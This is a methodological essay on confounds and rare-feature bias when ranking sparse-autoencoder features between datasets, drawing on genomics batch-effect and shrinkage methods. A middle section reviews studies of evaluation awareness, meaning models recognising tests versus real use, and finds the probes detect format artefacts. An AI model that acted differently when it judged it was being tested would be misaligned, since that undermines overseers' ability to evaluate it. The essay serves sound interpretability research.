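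The right choice therefore depends on what made the documents longer and what the researcher wants to know. Someone auditing how often users see caveats should use the unadjusted frequency, even if B has more caveats only because its responses are longer. Someone looking for the model's representation of caution needs to rule out that the feature responds to long text in general. If it isn't clear whether the caveats made the documents longer, the researcher can report the difference with and without adjusting for length. A feature that ranks high only without the adjustment may still be a real finding, but the researcher should list length as a possible explanation alongside the feature's label.

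## How can formatting or source be mistaken for the concept?

Suppose a researcher is looking for the feature that represents a concept. The prompts in dataset A have the concept and those in dataset B lack it. But 800 of A's 1,000 prompts are structured, with labelled fields or numbered options, while 800 of B's 1,000 are free-form. One feature responds only to layout, firing on 50% of structured prompts and 5% of free-form ones in both datasets.

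| Format | Prompts in A | Feature fires in A | Prompts in B | Feature fires in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0 |
| Free-form | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 27 points |

The overall gap of 27 percentage points is about 14 standard errors, so it easily passes a Bonferroni correction, although the difference within each format is zero. The gap equals the difference in the mix of formats multiplied by the effect of format on the feature:

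$$(0.8-0.2)\times(0.50-0.05)=0.27$$

A much smaller imbalance can also produce a gap above the 0.03 cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used. If 55% of A's prompts and 45% of B's were structured, the gap would be 0.045.

The mix of formats can even reverse a real difference. Suppose another feature fires on 50% of structured prompts and 5% of free-form prompts in A, and on 60% and 15% in B. It fires 10 points more often in B within each format, but overall it fires on 41% of A and only 24% of B, so the ranking would list it as a feature of A. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

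### Tests that look like tests

Researchers have run into this problem while studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, to separate benchmark questions from chatbot users' messages. Benchmark questions usually follow a fixed template, such as multiple choice, and user messages usually don't, so an accurate probe may have learned to detect only the template.

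Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two possibilities with a two-by-two design. One dimension was context: whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from ordinary use, called deployment. The other was format, either a benchmark template or free-form text. This required four sets of prompts:

- questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics
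- opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a conversation benchmark, as free-form evaluation prompts
- the first messages in users' conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot logs
- ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as benchmark questions.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user messages 113. Devbunova therefore sampled user messages to match the benchmark's length distribution, with 1,076 prompts in each set. The probes used Llama 3.1 8B's activations on the last token. The table shows the share of each set that the layer 24 probe classified as evaluations.

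| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe in the first row classified nearly all the reformatted user messages as evaluations but none of the MuTual lines. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone without a template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone. Other layers gave similar results.

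Training on all four sets, which Devbunova calls paired training, reduced the error on reformatted messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe then learned a signal for context that doesn't depend on format. The evidence for this is weaker, because the design separated context from format but not from source. The test prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts, and every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's typical topics could do just as well. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue also contains little to show that it belongs to a test. The paired probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations, although that may be because those prompts resemble user requests.

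The experiment tests only linear probes on one model, so its percentages don't carry over to SAE features, but the flaw in its data does. A probe learns a single weighting, so once layout separates the training sets almost perfectly, using other differences would barely improve its fit. A contrast scores each feature separately, so a real feature for context could still appear on the list. But features for answer options and labelled fields would differ by close to 100 percentage points between benchmark questions and user messages, and would probably fill the top of the ranking.

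### Three features on the same prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts in a study of 37 open models. They first asked the models whether 500 chat transcripts came from evaluations. The best model had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the two-by-two prompts, the best AUC was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, because it called nearly everything in a benchmark template an evaluation.

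Some of this drop may come from the labels, since a model can't reasonably be expected to recognise a line of small talk as a test. Another model scored 0.329, which is further from chance than the best score, 0.622. So even the best score might reflect a surface property that happens to correlate with the labels.

Nayan and colleagues also ran the prompts through Gemma 3 1B with an SAE and ranked features by the difference in mean activation between evaluation and deployment prompts. Feature 547 had the largest difference in favour of evaluations, with a mean of 23.1 against 15.9. The means within each set of prompts look quite different for this feature and the next two on the list.

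| Prompts | Context | Feature 547 | Feature 134 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Same, in formal wording | Deployment | 1.0 | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| MuTual lines | Evaluation | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| User messages | Deployment | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |
| Same, in formal wording | Deployment | 46.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |

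Feature 547 is almost silent on structured prompts, whatever their context. On free-form prompts it seems to favour evaluations strongly, 44.6 to 13.8. But a formal rewrite of the same user messages raises their mean to 46.6, above that of the evaluation prompts, so wording alone can produce the whole difference. (A figure caption in the paper says that the feature responds to question-and-answer scaffolding, which is hard to square with means below 3 on the prompts that have it.)

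In both formats, feature 134 is higher for evaluations than for ordinary user messages, by 1.6 and 5.2. The average difference, 3.4, is a little over half of the overall gap of 6.0. The rest of the gap arises because the deployment prompts also include formal rewrites, which lower this feature, while the evaluation prompts have none.

Feature 15800 is the most interesting of the three because its activation differs strongly between evaluation and deployment prompts in the same template. But it does not activate on the MuTual lines, and the tokens most associated with it are "Statements" and similar words in Hindi and Spanish. It probably tracks the phrasing of certain benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and give no standard errors for the means.

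### Using features to find the confound

The same sensitivity to formatting can help find flaws in a dataset. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary work from Anthropic on classifiers that separated harmful from harmless prompts about biology. One feature with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting. It was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, mostly on harmless ones.

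Removing this feature and retraining the classifier lowered performance on most of the test datasets. Several of those datasets shared the same correlation, so a classifier that used it scored higher on them. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the feature belonged in the classifier. On the prompts that people had written, removing the feature made no difference.

Bricken and colleagues then took 300 random harmful prompts and added three formatting instructions to each, one at a time, making 900 altered prompts. The classifier rated almost all of them harmless, and so did a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The harmful requests were still there, so the added instructions must have caused the change. But because the 900 prompts combine 300 requests with only three instructions, they aren't independent tests, and a claim about academic formatting in general would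 be based on only three examples.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that features seem "particularly well suited" to finding spurious correlations in labelled text. For comparison, they looked at which texts activated the individual entries of the raw activations with the largest weights. Those texts led them to try adding polite thanks to the prompts, which changed far fewer classifications than the feature-based approach did.

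Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the claim against a simpler baseline. They trained classifiers to tell human text from ChatGPT text using only the last token. The best single feature had an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation, as in the case that Jiang and colleagues mention. It could separate the two classes because AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic regression, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so it could have led the researchers to the same flaw.

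The logistic regression is a better baseline than the one in the Anthropic study because it uses all of the classifier's weights. Individual entries of the activations are hard to interpret, so they were unlikely to point to a clear pattern. But Kantamneni and colleagues had already used the SAE to find the punctuation problem, so they knew what to look for when they ran the regression. They also acknowledge that SAE features come with ready-made labels and can reveal several patterns, whereas a classifier gives only one direction.

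Features therefore seem to be a convenient way to notice a confound, but they have no proven advantage over simpler methods. A researcher who suspects that the final character is the confound can find out by counting final characters, without using a model.

Checking the labels of top features is a less reliable way to spot the problem. In another of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the best feature for headlines from the Obama years had the label "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations", which is obviously suspicious. But the best feature for the phrase "living room" had a good label and an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because the feature was tied to the English phrase. Every text in the original dataset was in English, so the contrast could not have revealed this.

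### Batch effects and the design matrix

In biology, a batch effect is a difference between samples caused by how or where they were produced. The measured activity of thousands of genes can differ between samples because a laboratory processed them on different days or with different supplies. In 2007, Spielman and colleagues reported that 1,097 of 4,197 genes differed in activity between people of European and Asian descent. Akey and colleagues replied that the two populations' samples had also been processed on different dates. Comparing samples from one population processed on two dates gave even more differences than comparing the two populations.

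A batch of text could be all the documents from one website, export tool or prompt template. A batch raises some features, lowers others and leaves most unchanged, so correcting for document length doesn't remove its effects, just as correcting for sequencing depth doesn't remove batch effects in biology.

If the researcher knows each document's format, the usual solution is to include it in a linear model. For the pooled value $y_i$ of a feature on document $i$, this is

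$$y_i = \alpha + \beta g_i + \gamma f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for documents in A and 0 for those in B, $f_i$ is 1 for structured documents and 0 for free-form ones, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between datasets at a fixed format, and $\gamma$ is the effect of format. In the opening example, $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\beta$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.45.

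The design matrix lists the values that multiply these coefficients, with one row per document. Law, Zeglinski and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to creating design matrices for gene expression experiments*, explain how biologists construct it. Here there are only four different rows, for structured and free-form documents in A and then in B:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&0\\1&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

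The first column is for $\alpha$, the second for the dataset and the third for the format. More columns can account for source, language or topic.

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence*, show what this model does with two groups. It computes the difference between groups within each batch, then takes a weighted average. With formats as batches, format $k$ has the weight

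$$\nu_k=\frac{1}{1/n_{kA}+1/n_{kB}}$$

where $n_{kA}$ and $n_{kB}$ are its numbers of documents in A and B. If the variance $\sigma^2$ is the same in both formats, the variance of the estimated difference is $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of the weights. In the example each format has a weight of 160, for a total of 320. An equal mix of formats would give 500. The adjustment therefore works, but the 1,000 documents in each dataset are worth only 640.

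| Structured documents in A and B (of 1,000 each) | Equivalent documents per dataset with an equal mix | Standard error, relative to an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 800 and 200 | 640 | 1.25 |
| 950 and 50 | 190 | 2.3 |
| 990 and 10 | 40 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 and 0 | 0 | No estimate |

Nygaard and colleagues explain that when formats are unevenly distributed, removing the format effect by subtracting each format's average from the whole table of features also removes part of any real difference between the datasets. Every later comparison on the adjusted table would then understate that difference. In the example, a real difference of 10 points would shrink to 6.4.

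Subtracting only the $\gamma$ estimated by the model avoids this, but a later test that ignores format will still treat the data as 1,000 documents per dataset instead of 640. Its test statistics will be 1.25 times as large as they should be. If no feature differed, about 12% of features (about 7,700) would have a p-value below 0.05, instead of 5% (3,277). Collecting more documents in the same proportions doesn't fix this inflation.

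Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. They flagged 2,011 genes when they removed batch effects before testing, but only 11 when they included the batch in the model. The true number is unknown, and the results also depend on how analysts treat repeated measurements of one sample, but the gap shows that correcting for batch before testing, rather than during it, can change the results substantially.

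Permutation tests need a similar change, because shuffling labels across all documents can't detect a confound. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each format, every shuffled version of A still has 800 structured documents. The raw gaps in the shuffled data then centre on 27 points, so the observed gap of 27 is typical.

### Adjusting for unknown causes

Often nobody has recorded what differs between the sources. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) tries to estimate such hidden factors from the data. It relies on the fact that a hidden factor usually affects many genes at once, leaving a shared pattern across samples. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, describe four steps:

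1. Subtract the estimated group difference from each gene, then look for patterns shared across genes in what remains. Keep those stronger than chance would produce.
2. Find the genes that follow each pattern.
3. Use those genes' original values to construct a surrogate variable, which has one value for each sample.
4. Add the surrogate variables to the design matrix and test the groups again.

Step 3 returns to the original values because step 1 removes any part of the hidden factor that is correlated with the group. In 1,000 simulated studies with one hidden factor, the method found exactly one surrogate variable 99.5% of the time, and that variable's average correlation with the true factor was 0.95. Gene rankings also became nearly as stable as in data without a hidden factor.

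The same procedure could be applied to a table of pooled feature values, where a change of format should also affect many features together. But SVA cannot distinguish unwanted patterns from other patterns. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that it can remove real biological differences that the researcher didn't know about. Similarly, if the concept is politeness and some documents in A are much more polite than others, politeness features will vary together within A, and SVA may adjust for that variation as if it were a nuisance.

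Another approach, called removing unwanted variation (RUV), uses negative controls. These are genes that the researcher assumes the condition of interest doesn't affect. *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest are observed* (2012) attributes it to Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed and gives the model as

$$Y=X\beta+W\alpha+\varepsilon$$

For features, $Y$ is the table of documents by features, and $X$ holds the dataset labels. $W$ holds each document's values for the unknown factors, and $\alpha$ here is the effect of those factors on each feature. For a negative control, $\beta$ is zero, so any pattern the controls share must come from $W$. The researcher estimates $W$ from the controls and then includes it when testing all the other features.

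Features for line breaks, tabs and answer letters would be natural controls in a search for politeness. Biologists often use housekeeping genes, whose activity stays fairly stable, as controls, but there is no established list of equivalent SAE features. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* counts a set of controls as good enough if using it improves the results on various checks. That is reasonable when prior knowledge is available to check against, but when nobody has yet identified a concept's features, it is harder to tell whether the adjustment removed the confound or the concept.

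Samples can also serve as controls. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* includes the same reference material in every batch and expresses each measurement relative to it. A text study could similarly put a fixed set of documents through every template or export tool it uses. Any difference between the resulting versions of a document would come from the processing.

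Batch correction methods need care even in their own field. Melsted's *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses are often poorly calibrated* bases its conclusion on a comparison of eight popular methods. For most feature comparisons, it seems safer to record each document's format and source and include them in the design matrix than to estimate them afterwards.

### When format and dataset coincide

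If every document in A is structured and every document in B is free-form, then $f_i=g_i$ for all documents. The model becomes

$$y_i=\alpha+\beta g_i+\gamma g_i+\varepsilon_i=\alpha+(\beta+\gamma)g_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The data determine only the sum $\beta+\gamma$. For any number $c$, replacing $\beta$ with $\beta+c$ and $\gamma$ with $\gamma-c$ gives the same predictions. If the feature fires on 50% of A and 5% of B, the concept might account for all 45 points of the difference and format for none, or the reverse. The concept might also lower the firing rate by 10 points while format raises it by 55. More documents of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate $\beta$ from $\gamma$.

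Some software will return an answer anyway. For example, a regression that penalises large coefficients would make $\beta^2+\gamma^2$ as small as possible. With a very light penalty, it would assign about 22.5 points to each coefficient. The penalty produces this split, and the data don't support it.

Hidden-factor methods can't solve this either. When format and dataset coincide, the first step of SVA removes the format difference along with the group difference, so SVA can't detect it afterward. *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest are observed* notes that SVA works well only if the unwanted factors are not too correlated with the factor of interest. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies in complex datasets* gives the same warning about the version of RUV that uses replicate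 samples. More recent methods haven't solved the problem, and *A novel batch effect correction framework for robust integration of high-variance data* still lists uneven representation of groups across batches as an obstacle.

### Crossed designs and paired rewrites

The solution is to collect new data with a crossed design, which includes every combination of concept and format, such as 500 documents in each of the four cells. The columns for dataset and format are then uncorrelated, and the overall difference between A and B is the average of the two differences within formats. If the variance is similar, this estimate is no less precise than one from 1,000 documents per dataset in a single format.

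Researchers should still report the two differences separately. Feature 15800 had a large difference in one format and almost none in the other, which an average would hide. Testing whether the two differences are equal takes more data than testing their average, because the standard error of the gap between them is twice as large.

When the missing combinations don't exist naturally, a researcher can create them by rewriting documents. If each document appears in both formats, its topic and author stay the same, so the change within each pair directly measures the effect of format. Each pair counts as one observation. The comparison also identifies features that respond to format, which the researcher can compare with the top of the original ranking.

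Rewriting can introduce artefacts of its own. When DeepSeek-V3 turned user messages into benchmark questions, it sometimes filled in answers despite instructions not to include solutions. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the format effect, but in another study such an artefact could just as easily create an apparent format effect.

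Two other problems are harder to fix. First, only user messages that suited a benchmark template were rewritten, so the rewritten set may cover different topics from the original messages. Second, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote only deployment prompts, so its typical phrasing is a clue that a structured prompt is not a real benchmark question. The paired probe may have used that clue to reach its 7.2% error.

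A better design would have the same model rewrite prompts from both contexts. It would also include sham rewrites, in which the model rewords a prompt without changing its format. If a feature changes as much after a sham rewrite as after a change of format, it is responding to the rewriting model's style.

The rewrite also has to break the link between format and label. Nayan and colleagues report that a probe for evaluation awareness kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts from another dataset, and they take this as evidence that the model's representation doesn't depend on format. But the rewrites added the same introduction or closing instruction to every prompt. Any difference in wording between the evaluation and deployment prompts remained, so the probe could still have used it.

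### Several sources in each group

Rewriting is less useful for differences of source, because nobody can list everything that distinguishes two websites. The best remedy is to find sources that contribute to both groups. For example, a general encyclopaedia has both medical and legal articles, so comparing them within the encyclopaedia removes much of the effect of house style. The design matrix then includes an indicator column for each source except one.

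If no source covers both subjects, the researcher can take medical texts from ten websites and legal texts from ten others. Each website counts as one observation, and the peculiarities of a single site affect only a tenth of its group. Leaving out one site at a time also shows whether a feature's rank depends on any single site. This works for properties that vary between sites within a group. If all ten legal sites number their paragraphs and none of the medical sites do, the researcher can't tell whether a feature responds to the numbering or to the legal content, and adding more legal sites with numbered paragraphs won't help.

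## Why do rare features reach the top of the ranking?

Even when the documents are independent and well matched, some scores rank the rarest features first. Suppose in the running example a feature for Norse mythology fires on 3 of A's 1,000 documents and none of B's, while a feature for rhetorical questions fires on 300 of A's and 200 of B's. The t-statistic in the table is the difference in means divided by its standard error.

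| Feature | Fires in A | Fires in B | Ratio | Difference | Cohen's d | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norse mythology | 3 | 0 | infinite | 0.003 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 0.25 |
| Rhetorical questions | 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 0.100 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 0.0000002 |

The p-value for Norse mythology is 0.25. If the datasets don't differ, each of the three documents is equally likely to be in A or B, so the chance that all three are in the same dataset is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25.

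Only the ratio ranks the Norse mythology feature first, and many other features will tie with it. If 8,000 of the 65,536 features fire on exactly three documents each and none truly differs between the datasets, about 1,000 of them will have all three documents in A by chance. Their ratios would be infinite, so they would fill about the first 1,000 places.

Rare features are less likely to reach the top when features are ranked by t-statistic, because A and B each have 1,000 documents. If a feature fires with similar strength on $k$ documents in A and never in B, its t-statistic is about $\sqrt{k}$, so a feature that fires on only three documents can't score more than about 1.7.

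### Variances that are too small by luck

Cohen's d and the t-statistic both divide by an estimate of how much the values vary. With few independent observations, this estimate can be far too small.

Suppose a study compares three fine-tuned models with three controls, collects 1,000 responses from each, and treats each model as one observation. A Norse mythology feature fires once in each fine-tuned model and never in the controls, so the counts are 1, 1, 1 against 0, 0, 0. Because the counts don't vary within either group, the estimated standard deviation is zero and both Cohen's d and the t-statistic are infinite, although the evidence is only three firings against none. Counts that average one would normally vary by about one from model to model, so the perfect agreement is due to chance.

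The feature for rhetorical questions fires 320, 270 and 310 times in the fine-tuned models and 190, 230 and 180 times in the controls. The averages are still 300 and 200, but d is 3.8 and t is 4.6, so both scores now rank Norse mythology higher. This can happen even when the variance isn't exactly zero. Among 65,536 features, many will have variance estimates several times too small, which moves them up the ranking.

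### Adding a constant to the counts

The simplest way to fix the ratio is to add a constant $c$, called a pseudocount, to both counts. This has little effect on a count of 300 but a large effect on a count of 3. The table also includes a feature for recipes, which fires on 30 documents in A and 10 in B.

| Feature | Counts in A and B | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=5$ | $c=10$ | $c=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
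| Norse mythology | 3 and 0 | infinite | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| Recipes | 30 and 10 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Rhetorical questions | 300 and 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

The four constants from 0.5 to 50 each produce a different ranking, and the researcher cannot tell from a single feature's counts which constant to use.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, ran into this problem when they looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Ranking words by the difference in proportions favoured very common ones such as "to" and "the", while ranking them by ratio favoured obscure ones. For example, the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby". Adding 0.5 to the counts made the ratios finite but left words like "bankruptcy" and "Chinese"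 at the top.

The constant added to each firing count should also depend on the size of the dataset. If A has 1,000 documents and B has 10,000, adding one to both counts makes a feature that never fires look ten times as frequent in A.

In genomics, *ABSSeq* uses pseudocounts that depend on how active a gene is, so genes with small counts no longer tend to have the largest ratios. But Love, Huber and Anders (2014) point out in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* that a fixed pseudocount adjusts only for low counts, and ignores the number of samples and differences in variability between genes.

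### Empirical Bayes shrinkage

Shrinkage starts from an estimate of how large true differences usually are. Let $y_i$ be the measured log fold change of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ its true value. The measurement has standard error $\sigma_i$, and true values vary around zero with standard deviation $\tau$:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The second distribution is called the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two and gives the average true value for features with this measurement:

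$$\hat\theta_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\, y_i$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the measurement is precise, so the estimate barely changes, and close to 0 when the standard error is much larger than $\tau$. In that case, a huge measured difference is more likely to come from a large error, which is common, than from a large true difference, which is rare.

The method is "empirical" because it estimates $\tau$ from the data. Measured values have variance $\tau^2+\sigma_i^2$, so if features with $\sigma_i^2 = 0.26$ have log fold changes with a variance of 0.51, the other 0.25 must reflect true differences. This estimate requires data from many features.

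The next table uses $\tau = 0.5$ and base-2 logarithms, in which 1 means a doubling. We add 0.5 to every count to keep the logarithms finite.

| Feature | Measured log fold change | Standard error | Fraction kept | Shrunk log fold change | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norse mythology | 2.81 | 2.18 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| Recipes | 1.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| Rhetorical questions | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.47 |

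Recipes now rank first, which seems sensible. Their difference is larger than that of rhetorical questions, and the data support it much better than the difference for Norse mythology.

The result depends on the estimate of $\tau$. *aFold* notes that when many genes differ, DESeq2's learned prior becomes flat and shrinks estimates very little. Feature comparisons could easily have this problem, since a difference in text length or formatting can change thousands of features. If such a confound raised $\tau$ to 2, the estimated ratio for Norse mythology would rise from 1.1 to 2.4, well above the 1.5 for rhetorical questions. Researchers should therefore address confounds before shrinking the ratios.

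### Log-odds with an informative prior

Monroe and colleagues' own solution adds a different constant for each word, based on how common the word is overall. For a feature that fires on $y_A$ of $n_A$ documents in A and $y_B$ of $n_B$ in B, the equivalent score is

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_A+\alpha}{n_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha} - \log\frac{y_B+\alpha}{n_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the size of an imaginary prior sample and $\alpha$ is $\alpha_0$ times the feature's overall firing frequency. For whole vocabularies, this is called an informative Dirichlet prior. The score's variance is approximately

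$$V = \frac{1}{y_A+\alpha}+\frac{1}{n_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha}+\frac{1}{y_B+\alpha}+\frac{1}{n_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha}$$

and the ranking uses $z = \delta/\sqrt{V}$.

Most of the correction for rare features comes from dividing by $\sqrt{V}$. With a prior sample of 100 documents, $\alpha$ is 0.15 for Norse mythology, so its adjusted counts are 3.15 and 0.15, a ratio of 21. A feature that fires on 300 documents in A and none in B would have adjusted counts of 315 and 15, also a ratio of 21. The two features have the same ratio after the prior is added, but dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ gives them $z$ scores of 1.2 and 12.5. Recipes score 2.9 and rhetorical questions 4.9.

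In the abortion speeches, ranking by $z$ scores alone moved words such as "women" and "baby" up the list, but some function words still ranked too high. The informative prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20 with stems of words such as "infant", "brutal" and "alive".

Ranking by $z$, like ranking by p-value, does not order features by effect size. The formula also treats each count as an independent draw. Monroe and colleagues apply it to individual words, which Lijffijt and colleagues showed to be unreliable.

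To get a shorter list, Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and sets unclear differences to exactly zero. They tested it on speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan differences. Only a handful of words kept nonzero scores, all very small.

### Moderated t-statistics

Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, applies shrinkage to the variance in a t-test and leaves the difference itself unchanged. The method is part of limma, a widely used genomics package. If gene $g$ has an estimated variance $s_g^2$ with $d_g$ degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of group averages), the moderated variance is

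$$\tilde s_g^2 = \frac{d_0 s_0^2 + d_g s_g^2}{d_0+d_g}$$

Here $s_0^2$ is a typical variance and $d_0$ is its weight, in degrees of freedom. The method estimates both from all the genes. If variances differ little between genes, $d_0$ is large and the method shrinks each gene's variance strongly toward $s_0^2$.

One of Smyth's examples compares mutant and normal zebrafish using only four microarrays. One gene had an ordinary t-statistic of 39.1, the largest among the 30 genes in the published table, because its estimated variance was only about 0.003. The typical variance was 0.051, with $d_0 = 4.17$ and $d_g = 3$. Shrinkage raised the gene's variance estimate to 0.031 and lowered its t-statistic to 12.4, which moved it to 16th place. After shrinkage, the two measurements of the mutated gene ranked first and second, and two measurements of a gene it is known to affect ranked third and fourth.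 Neither the ordinary t-statistic nor the fold change produced that order.

In the comparison of three fine-tuned models with three controls, $d_g$ is 4. If $d_0$ is also 4 and features as rare as Norse mythology typically have a variance of 0.5, the moderated variance for the Norse mythology feature is 0.25, and its t-statistic falls from infinity to 2.4. If the rhetorical question feature has a variance typical of features that common, its t-statistic stays at 4.6, so it ranks first again.

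This example needs a separate typical variance for each level of firing frequency, because counts near 250 vary much more than counts near zero. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies* describes a version of the test that does this. Even with that version, the p-value for Norse mythology would be 0.04, whereas simple counting gives 0.25. The test assumes roughly normal data, and zeros and ones are far from normal.

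The benefit also depends on the number of independent observations. With 1,000 independent documents on each side, $d_g$ is 1,998, so a $d_0$ of 4 has almost no effect. In Smyth's simulations, which had four degrees of freedom per gene, the moderated t-statistic was never worse than the ordinary one. It raised the AUC for finding the truly different genes from 0.750 to 0.771 when gene variances were similar, but only from 0.748 to 0.753 when they were very different. The simulated data followed the moderated method's assumptions, which favoured it in this comparison.

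### Shrinking both the dispersion and the fold change

DESeq2, the method that Love and colleagues introduced, shrinks two quantities. It models a gene's count in a sample with mean $\mu$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var} = \mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

where $\alpha$ here is the dispersion, the extra variation between samples beyond that of random counting. DESeq2 estimates it in three steps:

1. Estimate each gene's dispersion from its own counts.
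2. Fit a curve that shows the typical dispersion at each level of gene activity.
3. Pull each estimate towards the curve, more strongly when there are few samples.

If a gene's estimate is far above the curve, DESeq2 leaves it alone, because pulling it down could make an erratic gene look reliable.

DESeq2 then shrinks the log fold changes towards zero. The formula above is a simplified version of this step, since DESeq2 works with the probabilities of the counts themselves. Genes with less than one read per sample end up with log fold changes close to zero.

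Love and colleagues tested this by splitting samples from two strains of mice into two halves and comparing the strains separately in each. Only 21 of the 100 genes with the largest unshrunk fold changes in one half were also in the top 100 of the other, compared with 81 after shrinkage. But agreement between halves doesn't prove accuracy, because a ranking by overall activity would also be similar in both halves. Better evidence for accuracy comes from simulations where the true values were known, in which DESeq2's fold changes had consistently low error.

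A feature can't fire on more documents than the dataset contains, so its document count has an upper limit. A binomial model, or a beta-binomial one that allows extra variation, therefore suits this count better than DESeq2's model. *Fast effect size shrinkage software for beta-binomial models of allelic imbalance* explains that several of the shrinkage methods for gene activity extend easily to these models.

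### Too little shrinkage or too much

*Shared and distinct exonic parts in alternative paths of splicing bubbles* (Witoslawski, Aquino and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen without shrinkage. It uses simulated data to compare four ways of testing for changes in RNA splicing, the process by which cells join different pieces of a gene's RNA. The table counts false positives in genes where splicing did not change. For genes whose mix of RNA versions changed, it gives precision, the share of flagged gene segments that truly differed, and recall, the share of truly different segments that the test flagged.

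| Method | False positives in unchanged genes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage of dispersion | 1,508 | 0.816 | 0.520 |
| Shrinkage with a simple formula | 899 | 0.824 | 0.550 |
| Shrinkage with the full count model | 950 | 0.813 | 0.556 |
| Wilcoxon rank test | 705 | 0.800 | 0.528 |

Without shrinkage, the estimated dispersion often fell to its minimum, so the test treated the reads as independent. The same could happen to a feature that fires on only a few of the answers to 100 prompts. If those answers all come from different prompts, the estimated correlation within prompts will be zero.

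The evidence for shrinkage here comes from the false positives and the recall. Precision hardly changed and was slightly lower with the full count model than with no shrinkage. The Wilcoxon test, which doesn't estimate dispersion, had the fewest false positives in unchanged genes.

Shrinkage can also hide large true effects. A normal prior assigns almost no probability to very large differences, so it shrinks them along with the noise. In *Beyond Tweedie's Formula*, Sugasawa and Zhao (2026) examined 343 genes in airway cells with and without a steroid. The 90% interval for the effect excluded zero for 52 genes without shrinkage, 30 with a normal prior and 46 with their more flexible method. They take the low count as a sign that the normal prior shrinks too much, and the data did contain more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

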